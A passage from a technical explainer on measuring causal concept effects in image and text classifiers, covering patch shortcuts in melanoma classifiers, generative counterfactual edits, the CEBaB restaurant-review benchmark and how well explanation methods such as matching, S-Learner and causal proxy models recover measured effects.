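| Retrained | Patch inserted, malignant | 0.206 | 33.5% | 83.9% → 51.2% |

For the original classifier, removing a patch raised the malignancy score of 99.7% of the benign images, and inserting one lowered the score of 98.9% of the malignant images. Each intervention changed the score in the same direction for almost every image, so few opposing effects cancel out in the average.

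The two rows for the original classifier can't be combined into one CaCE. Removing patches measures the effect on the treated among benign lesions, and inserting them measures the effect on the untreated among malignant ones. Neither test covers benign lesions without patches, which make up almost half of the collection.

The removal test also shows that simply comparing images with and without patches would have exaggerated the patches' effect. The original classifier was correct on 99.9% of the benign images with patches and 53.7% of those without, a gap of 46.2 points. Removing the patches lowered accuracy on the first group to 78.8%, so the patches account for 21.1 points of the gap. The other 25.1 points come from other differences between the two groups of images. Nauta and colleagues suggest that patches may occur more often beside lesions that are clearly benign.

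The last row is the most surprising. The retrained classifier can't have learned to associate patches with benign lesions, because its training images contained no patches. Inserting one still made it miss a third of the malignant lesions. Part of the original classifier's response to inserted patches is therefore probably unrelated to the shortcut in its training data. To find out what a classifier learned from a biased collection, an auditor could compare it with one trained without the bias, as Nauta and colleagues did. The full effect, whatever its origin, can be used to judge whether patches are dangerous in the clinic.

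In a similar comparison, nearly all of the patches' effect came from bias in the training data. In *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, Penzel and Denzler (2025) trained four types of network on skin images with patches beside half of the benign moles, and again on images without patches. They gradually blended patches into ten melanoma images, using five patches for each, and measured how much the output changed per step. The average change was between 0.002 and 0.005 for the networks trained with patches, and between 0.00001 and 0.0006 for those trained without.

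The training procedure may explain why Nauta and colleagues' retrained classifier was more sensitive. They kept the early layers of a network trained on everyday photographs and adapted only its final layers to skin images. Penzel and Denzler found that most of their networks reacted more to patches when using general-purpose weights like these than after training on patch-free skin images. They suggest that colour is especially useful for recognising everyday objects.

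### When the edit itself changes the prediction

A changed prediction may reflect a flaw in the edit rather than the concept. *Evaluating the Clinical Impact of Generative Inpainting on Bone Age Estimation* (2025) used generative inpainting to produce three new versions of each of 200 X-rays of children's hands. On these versions, a model that estimates bone age became much less accurate, with an average error of 30 months. A model that predicts sex gave conflicting answers across the three versions for 29.5% of the patients. The editing must have caused this disagreement, because all three versions come from the same hand.

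A sham edit can serve as a control. Nauta and colleagues inpainted random ellipses in images that had no patches, which left the concept unchanged but added the same kind of artificial skin as removing a patch does. Most scores hardly changed, and those that did tended to move slightly towards "benign". Removing real patches moved scores towards "malignant", so traces of inpainting can't explain that result. As a control for inserting patches, they inpainted the area each patch would have covered. The large drops in score disappeared, so the patches caused the drops, not the loss of the skin beneath them.

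The sham edits also lowered the score sharply in a few images because the ellipse covered part of the lesion, and in a few others because it covered ruler marks.

### Generating the pair with an autoencoder

Nobody can cut out or paste in hair colour the way one can a patch. Goyal and colleagues therefore estimated CaCE with a conditional variational autoencoder, which learns to generate images with a chosen concept. Its encoder compresses an image into a latent code $z$, a short description, and its decoder turns a code back into an image. Both also receive the class label $L$ and the concept $C$. Training such a model normally means maximising

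$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid I, C, L)}\left[\log p(I \mid z, C, L)\right] - \text{KL}\left(q(z \mid I, C, L) \,\|\, p(z)\right)$$

where $q$ is the encoder's distribution over codes for image $I$. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises the distance between $q$ and a simple distribution $p(z)$, from which one can later draw new codes.

The decoder-only method doesn't start from a real image:

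1. Draw a random code $z$ and choose a class label.
2. Decode it twice, with the concept present and with it absent, keeping the code and the label the same.
3. Run the classifier on both images and subtract the second score from the first.
4. Repeat for many codes and average the differences.

The encoder-decoder method produces an individual effect for a real image:

1. Encode the image together with its class label and its actual concept value.
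2. Draw a code from the resulting distribution and decode it with the opposite concept value.
3. Run the classifier on the original and on the generated image, and subtract the score without the concept from the score with it.
4. For an average effect, repeat this for every image in the chosen set.

The first method averages over whatever the decoder produces, while the second lets a researcher choose the population, such as the images that the classifier gets wrong.

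Goyal and colleagues tested both methods on their controlled datasets of bars and scenes, where they knew the true effect. They also estimated the effect of blonde hair on classifiers that tell women from men. They had no true effect for faces, so they used edits by another image generator, StarGAN, as the reference:

| Images and concept | Share with the concept, first class / second class | Reference effect | Decoder only | Encoder-decoder |
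|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, red | 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| | 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| | 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| | 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Scenes, pasted object | 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.154 | 0.078 |
| | 99% / 50% | 0.328 | 0.31 | 0.291 |
| | 95% / 5% | 0.604 | 0.543 | 0.262 |
| | 99% / 1% | 0.694 | 0.651 | 0.345 |
| Faces, blonde hair (StarGAN reference) | 60% / 40% | 0.049 | 0.057 | 0.050 |
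| | 99% / 50% | 0.176 | 0.209 | 0.174 |
| | 95% / 5% | 0.468 | 0.479 | 0.474 |
| | 98% / 2% | 0.448 | 0.537 | 0.440 |
| | 99% / 1% | 0.523 | 0.585 | 0.513 |

The decoder-only estimates were within about 0.06 of the true effect for every set of bars and scenes. The encoder-decoder estimates were often about half the true effect, and for the bars with a 99/50 split the estimate was 0.04 when the true effect was 0.39. On the coloured digits, both methods were accurate to within 0.005.

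Goyal and colleagues don't explain the gap. The decoder-only method compares two generated images, which share any blur or other traces of generation. The encoder-decoder method compares an original with a generated image, so these traces affect only one side. Suppose the traces raise the score of every generated image by the same amount. That lowers the estimate for images that have the concept and raises it for images that lack it. The errors cancel if half the images have the concept, as in the 99/1 split. In the 99/50 split, about three quarters have it, so half of the error remains. This could help to explain the 0.04, but not the halved estimates elsewhere. Decoding each code twice, once with the original concept value and once with the changed value, would remove the problem.

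For the faces, the reference effect is itself an estimate. Goyal and colleagues computed it with the encoder-decoder procedure, comparing each real photograph with StarGAN's edited version. The encoder-decoder estimates agree with this reference to within 0.01 and the decoder-only estimates are further off, which seems to reverse the ranking from the tests with known effects, where the encoder-decoder method did worst. But the encoder-decoder estimates and the reference may share the same errors. For example, if blonde women in the training photographs wore more makeup, both generators might add makeup along with blonde hair. This is a good reason to give more weight to the tests with known effects.

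### Two diagnostic tests

Most real datasets have no known effect to compare with. Goyal and colleagues propose two checks on the generator for such cases and ran them on the coloured digits:

- **An effect that should be large.** They treated the class label itself as the concept. Changing a 3 into a 7 should greatly change the output of any decent digit classifier. The measured effect was 0.152, and the maximum on their scale is 0.2.
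- **An effect that should be zero.** They gave each image a dummy concept at random, with a probability of 0.5. The classifier had no reason to use it, and the measured effect was 0.003.

They consider both tests passed, but say that passing doesn't show an estimate is right, though failing would suggest it is substantially wrong. The tests don't check whether the generator confuses correlated concepts, because the dummy concept is independent of everything else in the image. A generator that added makeup whenever it added blonde hair could pass both tests and still give the wrong effect for hair. A harder test would use a concept that is correlated with others but known to have no effect, such as colour in the bars with a 60/40 split.

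The accuracy of the estimates also depends on the quality of the generator. On the digits, Goyal and colleagues' estimates were 8% to 49% closer to the true effect with a convolutional encoder than with a simpler one.

### Edits by diffusion models

Newer studies mostly use diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. These models can also edit an existing photograph from a written instruction. With *RoentMod* (2025), for example, researchers can add a chosen disease finding to a real chest X-ray and look for shortcuts in models that diagnose several conditions.

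Penzel and Denzler use the strength of the instruction to change a concept gradually. At each step, the editing model predicts the noise once with the instruction $c$ and once without it, then combines the predictions:

$$\bar{e} = e(z, \varnothing) + s\left(e(z, c) - e(z, \varnothing)\right)$$

Here $z$ is the partly denoised image, and a larger $s$ makes the edit follow the instruction more closely. Increasing $s$ from 1 to 15 gives a series of images, such as a dog with darker and darker fur. The researchers run the classifier on each image and average the absolute rate of change of its output along the series. Comparing only the endpoints could miss an effect. In their example, an age classifier might predict an older age as brown hair turns grey, but a younger one again when it turns fully white, because some young people bleach their hair.

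They trained one network on ordinary pictures of cats and dogs, one on dark cats and light dogs, and one on light cats and dark dogs. Darkening the fur in a single photograph of a dog flipped the predictions of both biased networks but not that of the ordinary one. However, the average rate of change was nearly the same, at about 0.011 for the biased networks and 0.010 for the ordinary one. Either the ordinary network also used fur colour, or the edit changed more than the fur. Darkening the background gave rates below 0.001 for all three. On ten photographs of cats, darkening or lightening the fur again changed the biased networks' outputs most.

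A measured effect applies only to the particular trained weights tested. Penzel and Denzler tested an age classifier after every round of training on a photograph of a young person with the hair edited to grey. The classifier's response to the edit fluctuated strongly from round to round, even though it labelled the original photograph correctly every time.

*Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) covers many more classifiers. Its diffusion model generates skin lesions from settings for seven structures that dermatologists check for melanoma. The researchers raised one setting from 0 to 1 while keeping the other settings, the initial noise and the target colour fixed. The images before and after the change are both generated, as in Goyal and colleagues' decoder-only method. The settings came from 64 benign images and 62 melanomas, so the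 effects apply to artificial lesions with realistic combinations of structures.

Increasing the pigmentation setting raised the raw melanoma score in all 15 classifiers trained on the ISIC 2020 collection, by 3.12 on average. A rise of that size turns a probability of 0.10 into 0.72. The score also rose in all six classifiers trained on HAM10000, by 4.01 on average. Dermatologists also use pigmentation, so it isn't an artifact. Increasing the setting for regression structures, areas where part of a lesion has faded, raised the score by 2.17 on average in the first six ISIC classifiers. In the HAM10000 classifiers, the average rise was only 0.53, and it was clear in one of the six.

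Almost any network responds to a visible change in an image, so the researchers also trained 18 classifiers on randomly shuffled diagnoses. They divided each effect by the spread of the classifier's scores on real images to make the classifiers comparable. Pigmentation had an average effect of 1.01 in the six melanoma classifiers and 0.23 in the shuffled ones. Tests on individual shuffled classifiers were still significant 13% of the time, although these classifiers had learned nothing about melanoma. A significant effect alone is therefore weak evidence that a classifier has learned to use a concept for diagnosis.

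In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, the researchers also checked whether their method could find a concept that they knew a classifier had learned. The first check was flawed. They trained a classifier to separate lesions with high and low scores for "blue-whitish veil", but the two groups differed more in their blood vessels than in the veil, and the method reported an effect of vessels. They then trained 16 classifiers on pairs of images matched on the other six structures. The generated edits identified the right concept in all 16, compared with 11 for TCAV.

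The generator still didn't change one concept at a time. According to a separate model trained on experts' labels, increasing the pigmentation setting raised the veil by 7.2 standard deviations and pigmentation by only 3.2. The figure of 3.12 is therefore the effect of everything the generator changes when that setting increases, and only part of it is due to pigmentation.

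## How was the restaurant-review benchmark built, and what does it measure?

Researchers can edit an image by pasting in a ruler or having a diffusion model darken a dog's fur. In early 2022, programs couldn't yet edit text that reliably, so Abraham and colleagues paid people to rewrite restaurant reviews. Their benchmark, CEBaB (Causal Estimation-Based Benchmark), contains reviews in several versions. Each edited version should differ from its original in one concept, such as the service, and human readers rated every version.

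### From 2,299 reviews to 15,089 texts

The original reviews come from OpenTable, a restaurant booking website. Christopher Potts, one of the researchers, downloaded a large set of them in 2010. Abraham and colleagues randomly drew 2,299 reviews from that set, focusing on restaurants in the United States. The sample leans towards unhappy diners, since 1,451 of the reviews had an overall rating of one or two stars.

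The four concepts are food, service, ambiance and noise. Each can be positive, negative or unknown, where "unknown" means the text expresses no opinion about it. Positive noise means the reviewer liked the noise level, usually because the restaurant was quiet.

The researchers recruited 254 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The work had three phases:

1. Editors rewrote a review to reach a given goal, such as making the service positive or hiding any opinion of the food. They had to keep everything else the same.
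2. Five workers labelled each concept as positive, negative or unknown.
3. Five workers gave each full text one to five stars.

A label or rating is accepted if at least three of the five workers chose it. Otherwise, the text is recorded as "no majority". The originals and edits total 15,089 texts, but not all of them have labels for all four concepts. For example, 14,065 texts have food labels, but only 9,541 have noise labels.

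Abraham and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a toy review: "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." Its labels are positive for food and ambiance, negative for service, and unknown for noise, and its rating is four stars. To make the food negative, an editor writes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter", and the rating drops to two stars. Editing the original to make the service positive instead gives "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter", which raises the rating to five.

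In this toy review, bad food therefore lowers the readers' rating by two stars and a friendly waiter raises it by one. A classifier might lower its prediction by only one star for the terrible lobster, and an accurate explanation of that classifier would have to show this smaller effect.

### Edit pairs

Two texts form an edit pair if they come from the same original and their labels differ for only one concept. One of the two can be the original, but two edits can also form a pair. For example, the version with terrible lobster also pairs with the edit "Excellent decor, but rude waiter", in which food is labeled unknown.

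Abraham and colleagues report these numbers of pairs:

| Concept | Negative and positive | Negative and unknown | Positive and unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 898 | 1,316 | 1,291 |
| Service | 851 | 857 | 938 |
| Ambiance | 947 | 585 | 472 |
| Noise | 1,145 | 208 | 260 |

The counts for noise are uneven, probably because most diners don't write about it. If a review doesn't mention noise, one editor adds a complaint about it and another adds praise for the quiet, and those two edits form a negative/positive pair. No editor needs to write a version that leaves noise out, because the original already does. Almost every review discusses food, so editors often had to remove those comments.

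By the definition, though, an original that doesn't mention noise should also pair with each of its two noise edits. That would make the negative/unknown and positive/unknown counts about as high as the negative/positive count, so the published noise counts seem to omit most pairs that include an original.

The imbalance makes some averages less precise than others. If individual effects vary equally, an average over 208 pairs has a standard error about 2.3 times as large as one over 1,145 pairs. The imbalance also affects how to combine results. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) averages over 24 interventions, so a rare change to noise counts as much as a common change to food. Each of the four concepts has six interventions, because each of its three values can change into either of the others.

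### How good are the edits?

In 99% of the edits, the majority label for the edited concept matches the editor's goal. If the five workers had picked labels at random, this would have happened about 21% of the time. A majority of workers also agreed on the star rating for 88% of the texts, compared with about 29% for random ratings. A few workers labelled texts they had written themselves, but removing those 642 votes changed the majority in only 24 cases.

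The editors often changed a lot of text. Abraham and colleagues counted the character changes in each edit and divided them by the length of the longer version. These ratios cluster around 0.28 and 0.77. They take this as a sign that the edits weren't trivial, which is fair, but an edit that replaces three quarters of a review also leaves more room for unintended changes.

Two workers wrote separate edits for 176 combinations of review and goal. In most cases, the two edits' ratings were within one star of each other. Readers' ratings rise by about one star on average when service changes from negative to positive, so the measured effect for a single review can depend heavily on who edited it, though averages over hundreds of pairs vary much less.

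The 99% figure shows that editors changed the concept they were asked to change, but not that they left the other three alone. The released data suggest that nobody checked this systematically. In the records for reviews 1753 and 1754, for example, the unedited concepts of each new version have the same votes from the same five workers as the original, so the labels appear to be copies. If an editor accidentally changed the text about the food while editing the ambiance, the food label would stay as it was.

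One original review complains that there are better places to eat in Boston's North End, and its food label is negative. An editor aiming to make the ambiance positive wrote "This is the best place to eat in the North End." The rating rose from three stars to five, but the food label stayed negative.

Some edit pairs hardly mention the concept they are supposed to differ in. In one pair from a random sample that Abraham and colleagues print, the first version reads "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and the second replaces "hated" with "loved". Three of five workers labelled the ambiance negative in the first and unknown in the second, so the two count as an ambiance pair. The first is rated one star and the second five stars. That four-star difference reflects the diner's verdict on the whole afternoon, and there is no way to tell how much of it concerned the ambiance.

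The labels also don't record how strongly a text expresses an opinion. In the same sample, "The food was average" has a negative food label, and changing "average" to "above average" makes it positive. In another pair, the pasta changes from flavourless and rubbery to amazing. Both count as changes from negative to positive, and the average effect of food includes both.

### Keeping related texts apart

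Abraham and colleagues split the texts into a training set, a development set for checking models during their design, and a test set. They kept each original and all its edits in the same set. Otherwise, a model could train on the toy review with the friendly waiter and then be tested on the version with the rude waiter, which has almost all the same words.

They also put a whole group of related texts into the training set if any text in it had no majority rating. Every development and test text therefore has a majority rating to compare predictions with. However, these sets leave out any review with a version that readers disagreed on too much to produce a majority, and a model may respond differently to such reviews.

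The released data contain 11,728 training texts, 1,673 development texts and 1,689 test texts, one more in total than the published figure. These training texts are the "inclusive" training set, which keeps all versions of each review. A smaller "exclusive" training set has only one version of each.

The exclusive set prevents a model from learning the effects too easily. If a model trains on both versions of the toy review, which differ only in the waiter and are rated four and five stars, it can learn directly that the waiter changes the rating by one star. Ordinary reviews seldom allow such a clean comparison, because a diner who praises the waiter often praises the food too. A model trained on them may confuse the two, and people need explanation methods that work on such models. Training on related versions would pull the model's effects towards the readers' effects, and an explanation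 method could then do well just by reproducing the readers' effects.

The exclusive set only partly restores ordinary conditions. The training groups average 6.7 texts, so if the researchers picked one text at random from each group, most of those texts are edits. An edit that makes the service good in a review of bad food weakens the usual link between food and service. The release also has an "observational" training set of the same size, which presumably contains only original reviews.

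Papers give different sizes for the exclusive set. Abraham and colleagues report 1,755 texts, which matches the released file. Gat and colleagues report 1,463, probably because they dropped the texts without a majority rating. The inclusive training set contains all 1,879 texts without a majority rating, and they make up 16% of it. If the exclusive set has the same share, dropping them would leave about 1,474 texts, which is close to 1,463. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) used the observational set and also gives its size as 1,755.

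The inclusive set is still useful for training explanation methods, rather than the model being explained. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) takes 19,684 training pairs from the set's human edits and keeps the development and test pairs for evaluation.

### What readers and BERT made of the same concepts

CEBaB lets researchers compare a concept's effect on readers with its effect on a model. Abraham and colleagues trained BERT on the exclusive set to predict ratings of one to five stars. They repeated the training five times and averaged the results. They expressed each effect in stars, using the rating BERT gave the highest probability for the model and the majority rating for readers.

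| Concept | Negative to positive: readers | BERT | Negative to unknown: readers | BERT | Unknown to positive: readers | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 | 1.37 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.82 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.23 |

When a concept changes from negative to positive, its effect on readers' ratings and its effect on BERT's predictions differ by less than 0.1 stars for food and noise. Ranking the concepts by the size of either effect gives the same order. Abraham and colleagues conclude that BERT has captured the real-world effects. That seems too strong for service, where the effect on BERT's predictions is 0.44 stars, or 45%, larger than the effect on readers' ratings. For ambiance, it is 0.34 stars larger. Chance differences between training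 runs don't explain the gap for service, since the standard deviation across the five runs was only 0.04.

The table seems to show that BERT gives service more weight than people do, though there is reason to doubt this gap. If the gap is real, confounding in the training reviews could cause it. If rude waiters tend to appear in reviews of bad meals, BERT may have learned to treat a rude waiter as a sign that the whole evening went badly. The table doesn't test this explanation.

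As with food, the effects of the two steps through "unknown" should add up to the direct effect if all the averages cover the same reviews. For service, BERT's two steps add up to 0.89 + 0.45 = 1.34, close to its direct effect of 1.42. The readers' two steps add up to 0.91 + 0.53 = 1.44, well above their direct effect of 0.98. The readers' two-step total is also well above the direct effect for the other three concepts.

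So the readers' averages for different changes must come from rather different reviews. Many negative/positive pairs may come from reviews that originally didn't mention the service, where an added remark about the waiter may matter less than in a review that was mostly about the waiter. The readers' averages also cover all three sets, while BERT's presumably cover only texts outside its training set.

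Comparing the two-step totals reverses the result, with service worth 1.44 stars to readers and 1.34 to BERT. Food is worth 2.39 stars to readers and 1.82 to BERT, so BERT also appears to underweight food. The published averages therefore can't establish that BERT overreacts to service. A better test would calculate both effects on the same pairs, which the data allow.

Close averages, as for food, don't prove agreement on individual reviews either, because opposite differences can cancel out.

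CEBaB can still test explanation methods, because they are judged against the change in BERT's output on each pair rather than the readers' ratings. Abraham and colleagues used these changes to rank several methods, and a simple matching baseline did surprisingly well.

### What the reviews leave out

CEBaB covers a single task, predicting the sentiment of a review. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that one task is enough to expose methods that don't work. That is reasonable, since a method that can't recover the effect of bad food on a star rating is unlikely to do better on medical records. Success on CEBaB is weaker evidence that a method will work elsewhere, because the reviews are unusually easy to edit. The longest text in the inclusive training set has 326 characters, and a concept often takes up a single clause. In a long news article, a concept might affect the choice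 of topics, quotations and adjectives throughout.

The four concepts also leave out much of what diners care about, including price, portion size and waiting times. One original review calls the food overpriced and bland. To make the food positive, an editor called it "cheap and tasty", which also changed the review's opinion of the price. CEBaB has no label for price, so even relabelling the review would not have revealed this change.

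*Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* points out that no formula connects the labels to the star ratings. As a result, nobody can calculate the correct effect of food on the readers' rating and check the edits against it.

Abraham and colleagues also made no effort to cover restaurants, cuisines or regions evenly. They endorse using the data only for scientific experiments on sentiment analysis and for testing causal explanation methods. An effect of 1.84 stars for food is an average over these American reviews from 2010 and their edits, and shouldn't be taken as an estimate for diners in general.

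The most basic limitation is that the edited reviews are guesses. The diner who met the rude waiter wrote one review in 2010, and a stranger in 2022 imagined what that diner would have written if the waiter had been friendly. The diner might have written a longer review, complained about something else or written nothing at all. Gat and colleagues call such edits approximate counterfactuals, because producing the true ones would require complete knowledge of how the reviews came about. Toker and colleagues object more strongly that comparing a method with human edits tests how well it imitates human editing, not whether it recovers causal effects.

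## Which explanation methods recover the effects measured in the reviews?

Each edit pair in CEBaB supplies a measured effect, the change in a model's output between two versions of a review. An explanation method has to predict that change without seeing the second version. Abraham and colleagues score each method by its ICaCE-Error, the average distance between the measured and predicted effects:

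$$\text{ICaCE-Error} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{(x, x') \in \mathcal{D}} \text{Dist}\left(f(x') - f(x),\; \mathcal{E}(x, c')\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of pairs, $f$ is the model being explained, and $\mathcal{E}(x, c')$ is the effect the method predicts for changing the concept to $c'$ in review $x$. Lower scores are better.

### Three ways to measure the distance

Both effects are vectors with one entry for each class. For a measured effect $a$ and a predicted effect $b$, Abraham and colleagues use three distances:

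$$\text{cosine} = 1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\| \, \|b\|}, \qquad \text{L2} = \|a - b\|, \qquad \text{norm difference} = \big|\, \|a\| - \|b\| \,\big|$$

Suppose the measured effect is (−0.4, 0, +0.4) and the predicted effect is (−0.2, 0, +0.2). The prediction has the right direction but half the right length. The cosine distance ignores length, so it is 0. The two vectors have lengths of 0.566 and 0.283, so the norm difference is 0.283. The L2 distance is also 0.283.

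Suppose the prediction is (+0.4, 0, −0.4), which has the right size but the wrong sign in both nonzero entries. The norm difference is 0, the cosine distance is 2 (its maximum), and the L2 distance is 1.13. Of the three, only the L2 distance responds to errors in both direction and size. For scale, a model that switches with complete confidence from one star rating to another produces an effect of length 1.41.

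### The matching baseline and the S-Learner

Two of the methods tested in 2022 need only the explained model's outputs and labels for the concepts. The first was meant as a simple baseline. In the toy review, the lobster and decor are excellent but the waiter is rude. To estimate the effect of making the waiter friendly, the baseline looks for another diner's review with the labels the edited version would have: positive food, ambiance and service, and no opinion of the noise. It then runs the model on both reviews and takes the difference between the outputs.

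This method, called matching, uses an existing input with the wanted concept value instead of an edited one. The two reviews share all four wanted labels, but they describe different meals in different words. For example, a "positive" label for food could cover both adequate pasta and the best lobster a diner has ever eaten.

Abraham and colleagues adapted the S-Learner, a method from causal inference. It fits a logistic regression that predicts the explained model's output from the four concept labels. To estimate the effect of a friendly waiter, it changes the service label, recomputes the regression's prediction and subtracts the original prediction. Two reviews with the same four labels therefore get the same predicted effect, even if their wording differs.

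Both methods need concept labels for the review they explain. Abraham and colleagues used classifiers to predict these labels from the text, so neither method had the human labels at test time.

### The 2022 results

The scores below are for the BERT star classifier, averaged over its five training runs. In the last row, the predicted effect is the difference between two random probability vectors.

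| Method | Uses the direction of change | Uses the other labels | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching baseline | Yes | Yes | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | Yes | Yes | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| ConExp | Yes | No | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| INLP | No, removal only | No | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| CausaLM | No, removal only | No | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| TCAV | No | No | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
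| ConceptSHAP | No | No | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Random vectors | No | No | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The matching baseline clearly has the lowest norm difference and roughly ties with INLP on cosine distance, but the S-Learner has a lower L2 error. The appendix in Abraham and colleagues' paper shows that the S-Learner also has the lower L2 error for all four models they explained with five star classes (BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and an LSTM, an older type of network). Their claim that the baseline is best at capturing both the direction and the size of effects is therefore too strong, as is the claim in later papers that it beat the other methods.

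For BERT, the average of the three distances is 0.62 for the baseline and 0.64 for the S-Learner, where lower is better. The baseline also does better for RoBERTa, but the S-Learner does better for GPT-2 and the LSTM. Overall, the two methods seem to have been about equally good in 2022.

The baseline and the S-Learner probably have different strengths because of how they make predictions. The baseline subtracts two actual outputs of the model, so its predicted effects tend to be about as large as real ones, but each prediction depends on which review the baseline draws. The S-Learner smooths over many reviews, which removes that noise but also shrinks the predicted effects.

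The results also depend on the number of classes. When BERT classified reviews only as positive or negative, the baseline's L2 error was 0.19 and the S-Learner's was 0.31.

### Was the comparison fair?

The baseline and the S-Learner used the direction of the change and the labels of the other three concepts. ConExp used only the direction. TCAV, ConceptSHAP, INLP and CausaLM used neither when making a prediction, although they did have access to the model's weights or its training. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge this difference in information and use it to explain part of the ranking.

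The missing direction could by itself explain TCAV's cosine distance of 1.00. Changing a waiter from rude to friendly has a measured effect exactly opposite to that of reversing the change. If a method predicts the same vector for both changes, its two cosine distances average exactly 1, no matter how well it identifies the classes that service affects.

INLP and CausaLM can only remove a concept, but that can be enough to get the direction of an effect right. If a review praises the food, the rating should fall whether the praise disappears or turns into a complaint, so a removal estimate can have the right sign for both changes. Its size can still be wrong, because in BERT, removing praise for the food has less than half the effect of replacing it with a complaint. And if a review doesn't mention the food, there is nothing to remove. INLP's scores fit this pattern, with the lowest cosine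 distance in the table and one of the highest norm differences.

The labels of the other concepts also help. When Gao and Chen hid a second concept, errors rose for a regression that was a version of the S-Learner.

Abraham and colleagues adapted TCAV and CausaLM, which originally produced one figure for a whole dataset, to predict effects on single reviews. They did not test how well any method estimates the average effect, CaCE.

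That omission matters because knowing the average barely helps on this benchmark. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* tested an explainer that, for a given change, always returns the average effect measured on the human-edited training pairs. Its L2 error for BERT was 0.80, about the same as the matching baseline's. A method could therefore accurately describe how BERT treats bad food in general and still score poorly.

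### How good is an error of 0.8?

A method that always predicted no effect would get an L2 error of about 0.8. Its L2 error and norm difference would both equal the average length of the measured effects. TCAV's two scores are nearly equal, at 0.82 and 0.78, which suggests that its predicted effects were tiny and that the measured ones had an average length of about 0.8. Only the S-Learner, with an L2 error of 0.74, clearly did better than predicting no effect.

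Tiny predicted effects would also explain a result that puzzled Abraham and colleagues. On norm difference, TCAV did much better than random vectors when there were two classes (0.30 against 0.52) but worse when there were five. With two classes, most edits leave BERT's prediction almost unchanged, so predicting almost no effect is usually right.

Cosine distance has a different flaw, which is that a random baseline can score well on it. *Causal Proxy Models* includes a baseline that picks a training review at random, ignoring the labels, and subtracts the model's output on the original review from its output on the random one. The baseline's cosine distance for BERT was 0.53, better than every method in the 2022 table.

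The explanation is arithmetic. Suppose the model is fully confident and predicts two stars for the original review, four for the edited version and five for the random review. The measured effect moves all the probability from two stars to four, and the predicted effect moves it from two stars to five. The vectors share the entry of −1 for two stars, so their cosine distance is

$$1 - \frac{(-1)(-1)}{\sqrt{2} \cdot \sqrt{2}} = 0.5$$

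This score comes entirely from subtracting the same original output when computing both the predicted and measured effects, so the random review contributes nothing to it. The matching baseline does slightly worse, probably because its matches share three labels with the original and so often get a similar rating. The predicted effect is then small, and its direction is mostly noise.

The 2022 comparison is therefore good evidence that none of these methods predicted individual effects well, but much weaker evidence about which of them was best.

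### Training a proxy to imitate the model under edits

A causal proxy model is a second network that learns how the explained model would respond to an edited review, without needing the edit at test time. It starts as a copy of the explained model. One training objective keeps its ordinary predictions close to the original's:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mimic}} = \text{CE}\left(f(x), P(x)\right)$$

Here $P$ is the proxy, and CE is a smoothed cross-entropy, which grows as the two sets of class probabilities diverge. The two versions of the method differ in how they specify to the proxy which concept to change.

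The input-token version adds a new symbol to the end of the review. There is one symbol for each change, such as "make the service positive". If $x'$ is the edited review and $t$ is the symbol, the second objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{input}} = \text{CE}\left(f(x'), P(x; t)\right)$$

The proxy takes the original review and the symbol as input and learns to predict the explained model's output for the edited review. The explanation for a new review $x$ is $P(x; t) - f(x)$.

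The hidden-state version has no symbol. It reserves a slice of the proxy's activations for each concept, which in BERT means 192 numbers in the tenth layer. To make the waiter friendly, it takes any other review $s$ with good service, runs the proxy on it, and copies the service slice into the proxy's run on the original review:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hidden}} = \text{CE}\left(f(x'), P_{H \leftarrow H_s}(x)\right)$$

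where $H$ is the service slice and $H_s$ is its value for review $s$. The copied slice is the proxy's only clue that the service has changed, so training pushes whatever the proxy needs to know about service into that slice. A third objective trains a small classifier to read each concept's label from its slice.

Both versions train on pairs of reviews, either the human-edited pairs from CEBaB's inclusive training set or 74,574 sampled pairs. In each sampled pair, two unrelated reviews have the same labels except for one concept. Sampling pairs this way uses the matching baseline's idea during training and requires labels but no edits.

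| Method, explaining BERT | Training pairs | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best 2022 result on each distance | None | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | Human edits | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Proxy, input token | Sampled | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Proxy, input token | Human edits | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Proxy, hidden state | Human edits | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

These improvements are large, even though the first row combines the best scores of several methods. The row with sampled pairs is the fairest comparison with the 2022 results, because the earlier methods did not use human edits. Proxies trained on human edits have the further advantage that they can learn how particular workers edit, because Abraham and colleagues allowed the same worker's edits to appear in both the training and test data.

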